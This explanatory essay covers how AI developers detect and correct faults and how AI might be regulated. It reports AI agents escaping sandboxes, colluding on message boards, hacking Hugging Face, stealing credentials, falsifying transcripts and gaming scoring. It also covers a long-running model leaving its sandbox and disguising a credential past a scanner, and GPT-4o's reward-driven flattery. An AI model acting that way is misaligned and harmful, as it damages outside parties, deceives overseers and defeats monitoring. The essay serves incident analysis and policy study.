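OpenAI updates ChatGPT by giving an existing model more training. In one stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

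An invented example shows how this could lead to flattery. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. OpenAI's main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the honest answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 70% and the ratings for 30%, the honest answer scores higher, by 6.8 to 6.2. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7 to 6. A moderate change in the weighting can therefore change which answer the training favours.

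OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. As with OANDA's large releases to banks, combining them made it harder to tell how much each had contributed. In its first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

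### Why the tests missed it

The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in a trial with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before a release, although its published guidelines instructed its models to avoid it. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

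The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured whether users liked the answers, which was much the same thing that the new signal rewarded in training. Too much flattery would therefore have looked like an improvement. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that people probably prefer a flattering answer when they compare two side by side, but hate flattery when it is everywhere. A staged release protects users only if a fault worsens at least one of the measurements.

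Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against good results from users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

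OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the test results looked good, and that testers' judgement would count for more. It would also add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Willison (2025), a software developer, found the first postmortem thin but compared the second to a good outage report. The promise about blocking releases is probably the most useful, because it also covers faults that nobody has yet written a test for. But it is weaker than an error budget, since no fixed limit forces managers to stop releasing.

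### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI returned to the version of GPT-4o it had released in late March. Altman had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included the March version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left a milder form of it.

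OpenAI had earlier warnings of more serious trouble. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, found that an earlier model sometimes gave disturbing answers to questions about suicide and eating disorders. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling e-mails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

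Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital, and three died. In one of these cases, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the withdrawn update came out. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

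In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions, and that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that the company designed the model's memory, simulated empathy and agreeable answers to make users emotionally reliant on it (Axios, *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*, 2025). These claims concern GPT-4o in general, which OpenAI first released in May 2024. The withdrawn update was in general use for only about four days, so it cannot account for harms that developed over months.

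On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports their main allegation, that the company presented its products as safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The company had acknowledged after the Raine lawsuit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The claims in all these suits are allegations, and it is hard to establish how far a chatbot contributed to any one person's death or delusion.

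Such harm is also hard to measure across all users. After August 2025 OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Any service this popular will have users who are already ill, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT made them ill. To find the effect of an update, the company would have to compare users who had it with users who did not.

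Suppose an update raised the share from 0.07% to 0.077%. A trial with 100,000 users on each version would find about 70 cases in one group and 77 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. With two million users on each version, the figures would be about 1,400 and 1,540, and the difference would usually be too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI had enough users for such a trial, but it would have had to look for distress and continue the trial until the harm had time to develop, which might take months.

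OpenAI made its main correction in August 2025, about five months after the e-mails, by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that it was better at recognising mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also began searching conversations for discussion of suicide and let parents receive alerts.

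Sycophancy also persists in other companies' models. Anthropic found it in 38% of conversations about spirituality with its model Claude and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures Willison quoted in May 2026.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Some users protested that the new model was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, writing "ok, we hear you all on 4o". Users' complaints thus led OpenAI to bring back a sycophantic model in August, after helping it remove one in April.

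OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

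On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users tried to build their own copies by training other models on GPT-4o's answers. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the most attached users might grieve as they would for a friend.

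The obstacles to change that Collingridge described were mainly expensive equipment and infrastructure. A small group's emotional attachment to GPT-4o was enough to delay its removal by six months. The delay was partly justified, because suddenly removing a model that people rely on for support could itself hurt them.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because most people had moved to newer models and it had given those models more of the warmth users missed, so it would be wrong to treat the retirement as a safety measure. The retirement was also incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, some business customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April, and software developers could still use it in their own products.

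### Three faults at once at Anthropic

A company may have trouble finding a bad change even when nobody disputes that it is bad. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains how three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. The bug sometimes made Claude ignore the most likely next word. Engineers had unknowingly hidden it with an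 earlier repair, which they removed in August because they thought it was no longer needed.

Users' complaints described different symptoms on different machines and did not point to one cause. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The company opened an incident only in early September, about four weeks after the first fault appeared. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) credits detailed user reports with helping the company isolate the faults. Engineers rolled back or corrected most of the faulty changes between 2 and 12 September, and the last repair was in place everywhere by 18 September. The correction lag was 44 days, compared with about five and a half hours for Cloudflare's outage that November.

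The main difference is that a crash is easier to detect than a bad answer. A computer can detect a crash without any information about what the user wanted, and crashes are normally so rare that even a few suggest a problem. A language model's answer can be poor in many ways, and some answers are poor even when the system is working normally. The same question may also get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

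Suppose a fault spoils 0.4% of answers. If it caused crashes, engineers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash in about 750 requests. But if it raised the share of poor answers from 5% to 5.4%, they would need a reliable way to grade answers, and would have to grade roughly 25,000 from each version to be reasonably sure of a difference.

Anthropic responded by making its tests more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems customers use. Some critics also wanted more basic checks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

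A similar problem occurred the following spring in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026. Engineers reduced how long the model reasoned by default, accidentally made it keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and told it to write shorter answers. They started investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. They had undone all three changes by 20 April, 47 days after the first.

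That is about as long as in 2025, although the comparison is a little unfair because the third change lasted only four days. The bug that discarded reasoning was the hardest to find. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed over a week to identify the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.6 missed the bug, but the newer Opus 4.7 found it when given enough of the surrounding code.

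## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using other software. OpenAI took about ten weeks to recognise what its agents were doing, longer than Anthropic had needed to track down the faults in Claude. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible, so it had no outside users to complain about it, unlike ChatGPT, whose users had complained about its flattery.

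### Ten weeks of warnings

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems so that it knows what safeguards to add. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, each agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied instead on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied software.

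The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents | 0 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and one team notices at about this time | 14 |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert but let the test continue | 46 |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage of the shared service | 53 |
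| 6 July | Staff bring a rebuilt service online | 55 |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | 56 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | 57 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 60–62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 65 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own agents | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | 70 |
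| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 106 |

In late May a team at OpenAI saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June the staff on call traced an alert to a security test whose agents were exchanging messages, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service. They blocked the weakness they had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not know about the message board, although other staff had found it twice before.

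The repair held for about 47 hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that nobody noticed the second breakout. Like the officials who returned the Comet to service in 1954, OpenAI had dealt with the faults it could think of and resumed before it understood the failure.

Rebuilding the service also left the main model unchanged. That model had trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, and erasing the old messages could not remove a habit it had acquired in training. On 8 July, its agents set up the new message board in a different way.

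### How OpenAI found out

From 11 to 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of source code. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack. The company reported it to law enforcement without knowing that it came from another AI company's test.

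OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. It discovered its part in the attack because agents went on to attack OpenAI too. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool reported unusual activity in the company's research systems, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the tests. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and created a new administrator account. The next day the two companies compared evidence and found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have identified the source without OpenAI's alert.

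OpenAI took 69 days to recognise the problem, counting from the first message, or 55 days from the agents' first access to the internet. The lag would be 91 days if counted from 20 April, when an agent left a file on the shared service. The alert of 27 June, which staff had traced to the right test, came 23 days before OpenAI recognised the problem and two weeks before the break-in. Stopping that test alone would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started work on 7 July or later. But a full investigation at that point might have kept OpenAI from starting them in the same environment.

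The break-in harmed Hugging Face, but the damage was limited. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data and called the incident a "warning shot". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that a similar breach at a bank or hospital could be much more serious. The incident is therefore best treated as a precursor.

### Why the agents did it

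OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received a high score. That score reinforced the behaviour, just as users' ratings had reinforced flattery in GPT-4o. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as the run went on. The company had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents on shared tasks, and it believes they extended this habit to agents they were not supposed to contact.

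The agents also had no safe way to give up. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to appear there. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and the more effort its agents put into a task, the more likely they were to join the message board.

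OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little generous, because engineers have since improved the monitors using what they learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alert on 27 June.

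Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks that talk of rogue machines distracts from OpenAI's responsibility. In remarks published by the institute, Khlaaf blames the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. OpenAI's corrections partly support this view. On 20 July it cut the test environments off from the shared service completely, which it could have done weeks earlier. But the agents also exploited several previously unknown weaknesses, so ordinary precautions might only have delayed them. Better engineering also would not have changed the main model's tendency to look for a way out.

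### Six days on site

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of these agents ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

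The investigators found that the attack was pointless even as a way to cheat. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. OpenAI's account emphasizes the agents' search for solutions online more. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main motive.

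Some agents refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead when a different agent told it to.

OpenAI decided what the inquiry could cover. The inquiry was limited to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The investigators answered seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not examine the warnings OpenAI missed in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, how training produced the behaviour, or whether the corrections would work. They therefore could not check OpenAI's explanation of why it took 69 days to recognise the problem.

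The investigators also could not experiment with the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could study only the records its agents had left, unlike the engineers who tested a Comet in the tank at Farnborough.

Those records had problems too. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. An aircraft cannot rewrite its flight recorder, which is part of what makes the recorder useful, but the agents had falsified parts of at least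 96 transcripts, apparently as small experiments in fooling the scoring system.

METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but concedes that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its decisions during drafting.

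Khlaaf rejects commercial secrecy as a reason for such restrictions. In comments quoted by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argues that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. The criticism seems fair, because even an honest investigator who needs the company's permission for each visit and set of data is much less independent than the NTSB.

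To its credit, OpenAI provided more material when the investigators pointed out gaps. Redwood Research's timeline shows that the transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had, and the final set covered just over 90%. The inquiry was more useful than OpenAI's account alone would have been, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. European law already requires developers to report serious incidents with the most capable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the main model involved.

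### Similar incidents

The investigators were not allowed to consider whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, but other evidence soon suggested that it was. According to The Next Web, two outside researchers searching the public web in late August for signs of AI agents acting without permission found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language wiki for programmers, where OpenAI agents had been sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions. That activity dated from May. OpenAI had known about it for weeks, but *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it.

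Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their agents went out of control, according to Brangham and Norris. In Meta's case, a model still in development broke into another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, explains that the model had internet access because an independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly.

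### The pause and the new safeguards

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Engineers isolated riskier work more strictly from the internet and other internal systems. The company also began monitoring every riskier test and training run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

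It is unclear how much of this was a response to the break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, but the company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also paused because of Astra, an unreleased model that appeared able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. The company's own rules required a pause for such a model.

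OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With fixed computing capacity, the company could therefore do about 17% less of that work than it could without monitoring. This is a substantial loss for a company competing to release better models, and a manager in a hurry would be tempted to reduce the monitoring.

The most useful change may be a rule about when to stop, which Knight Capital's staff did not have in 2012. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the work. Staff following this rule would probably have stopped the test of 27 June, because the activity behind the alert was real. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

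OpenAI shut down most versions of the main model by 23 July but overlooked one until 29 July. If correction means shutting down the model responsible, the correction lag was 78 days. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest training run under the new security requirements on 28 August, 108 days after the first message. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

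OpenAI also built a new test based on the incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment, where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced the behaviour behind the break-in. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

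### A model that OpenAI stopped in time

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in, OpenAI published an account of a more successful case. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry that spring. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, and they saw it do things that the company's tests had not revealed.

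In one case the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. In another case it disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner.

OpenAI withdrew staff access to the model and built new tests from these failures. Engineers trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows its work from start to finish and can pause it. When they put the model back into some of the situations where it had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious attempt to get around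 the safeguards in the following weeks.

OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, with some justification. Real use revealed failures that testing had missed, and the company corrected them before giving more people access. But it gives no dates for the failures or the pause, so outsiders cannot calculate the time between them. Staff also could not fully undo the GitHub post. They closed it quickly, but others had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries on the same benchmark cited it. This did no harm, but a leaked password could have spread just as easily.

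In both cases, the models kept trying where earlier models would have given up, and they escaped a sandbox. The main difference was how closely people were watching. A small group of employees was using the long-running model for tasks they had set, so they could tell when it did something they had not asked for, and OpenAI paused access in response. In the security tests, tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel without the monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere. Those agents were also supposed to be hacking, which may have made signs of an attack look less alarming to the staff who investigated on 27 June.

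OpenAI had restored the long-running model several weeks before 20 July, so its new monitor was probably in use before agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. The company had learned that a persistent model might break out of a sandbox and had built a safeguard against this, but had not extended it to its security tests. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake after its loss in 2011.

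## Proposals to regulate and investigate AI as aviation is

After the AI break-ins of 2026, many people wanted the United States to treat AI more like aviation. They had two jobs in mind, approval and investigation. The FAA approves aircraft before airlines can use them, and the manufacturer has to show that its design meets the agency's standards. Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, but the NTSB can only recommend changes.

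Aviation needs both regulation and investigation. The FAA approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding its software, and airlines discovered the danger only when one crashed. Investigators also show regulators which tests are worth requiring. For example, Britain began to require fatigue tests on unused cabins after the Comet inquiry. An AI regulator would have to write its first standards with much less such evidence.

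### Approval before release

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an AI version of the FAA in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. If a model was trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a qualified third party would have to test it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. The proposal does not include an independent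 investigator.

Amodei uses Collingridge's dilemma to explain why Anthropic did not ask for binding rules sooner. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic instead supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. He also thinks future models may need stricter rules, because those models will be more like nuclear material than aircraft.

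But people can know that a danger exists without knowing how to test for it. OpenAI had no required test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and its long-running model behaved in use in ways that no test had revealed. A model could pass every official test and still have a serious fault. Testing would still be worthwhile because it would catch some faults, but a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft's certificate is.

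The tests can be dangerous too. The Hugging Face break-in began during a hacking test. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic. A contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies. In one case they stole data, and in another they planted malicious software. A law that requires more of these tests would also have to require secure places to run them.

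Approval before release also would not cover models that a company uses only internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release does not adequately manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before its release.

Another objection is delay, which Amodei himself raises about medicine. He warns that drug regulators, who typically take seven or eight years over a new drug, could not cope with the number that AI may help discover. He worries less about delay in approving AI models, but it could slow corrections to them as well as new products. If OpenAI had needed a three-month review before restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, people would have used the flattering version for three months instead of a few days. An approval system would therefore need a fast route for repairs and rollbacks, like the one in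 aviation that let airlines return to the A320's earlier software within days.

Anthropic also has an interest in how Congress writes the rules. A large company can afford tests and auditors more easily than a new competitor can, and Amodei says Anthropic will give its proposals substantial financial backing. This does not make the proposal wrong. It would bind Anthropic too, and Freedman and Hadfield, who do not work for an AI developer, also want outside experts to check models. They point out that Boeing doesn't get to decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly. (The MAX is an awkward example for them, since the FAA relied heavily on what Boeing told it.)

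### The bills in Congress

The bill Anthropic took to Congress was weaker than the proposals in its chief executive's essay. Politico published a confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

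The court requirement matters most for the comparison with aviation. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have had to show that a model was dangerous. It is reasonable to fear that officials would block a model for political reasons, and a court would offer some protection against that. But proof of an imminent catastrophe will rarely exist before anybody has used the model.

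By early December Congress had three stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence for each advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive, has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before even internal use, which would close the gap METR identified. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve.

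Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. A developer that released a model every two months would release nine in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but somebody would first have to recognise the emergency. All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The White House is moving faster on safety audits. Its AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

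At a House hearing on 2 December, members of a cybersecurity subcommittee suggested that existing legislation might be enough to deal with AI-driven attacks, White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Existing law can punish a break-in or make somebody pay for it, but it is much less useful for finding out why a model carried it out.

### Who would investigate

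On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, METR published its view of what an outside investigation of an AI agent's misconduct should cover. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should establish what the agent did, how its reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then trace the behaviour to its origin in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

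The origin of a failure determines which correction will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model did this by mistake, perhaps while trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately avoiding supervision, it will find a way around the filter. The deletion looks the same in both cases, so a company that considers only the deletion itself may install the simple filter and think the problem is solved.

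METR says investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for signs that the model had done the same thing before. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would give AI investigators an advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot repeat a crash with the same aircraft. But when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later, OpenAI did not let it run the main model.

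A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR proposes shorter initial ones to establish the basic facts, much like aviation's 30-day preliminary reports. Giving outside investigators access to companies' models also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An organisation with access to several companies' unreleased models would be a much more attractive target.

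Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, want Congress to create a federal investigator modeled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports their argument that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that everyone who has examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. The new body would have legal authority to demand documents and testimony, staff who could examine the systems, and help from outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, Congress would specify what triggers an investigation, limit each one to the incident in question, shield some confidential information, and leave the work to a single agency.

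Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September that would create a five-member federal board to investigate AI-driven hacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board could subpoena witnesses and employ its own engineers and forensic experts. It would examine near misses as well as successful attacks, and would not assign legal fault. But the bill covers attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face may not count as either. A bipartisan bill introduced in November, after a series of technology outages, would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

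Congress can also investigate AI companies itself. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in and asked for answers by 1 October (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus*). But an inquiry like this happens only when a senator takes an interest, while the NTSB investigates aviation accidents regardless of congressional interest.

### What companies have to report

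Investigators can't start work until they hear of an incident. The table compares the main AI reporting rules with the NTSB's rules for American aircraft operators.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" |
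| EU code of practice | The same events, and serious cybersecurity breaches | First report in 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
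| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
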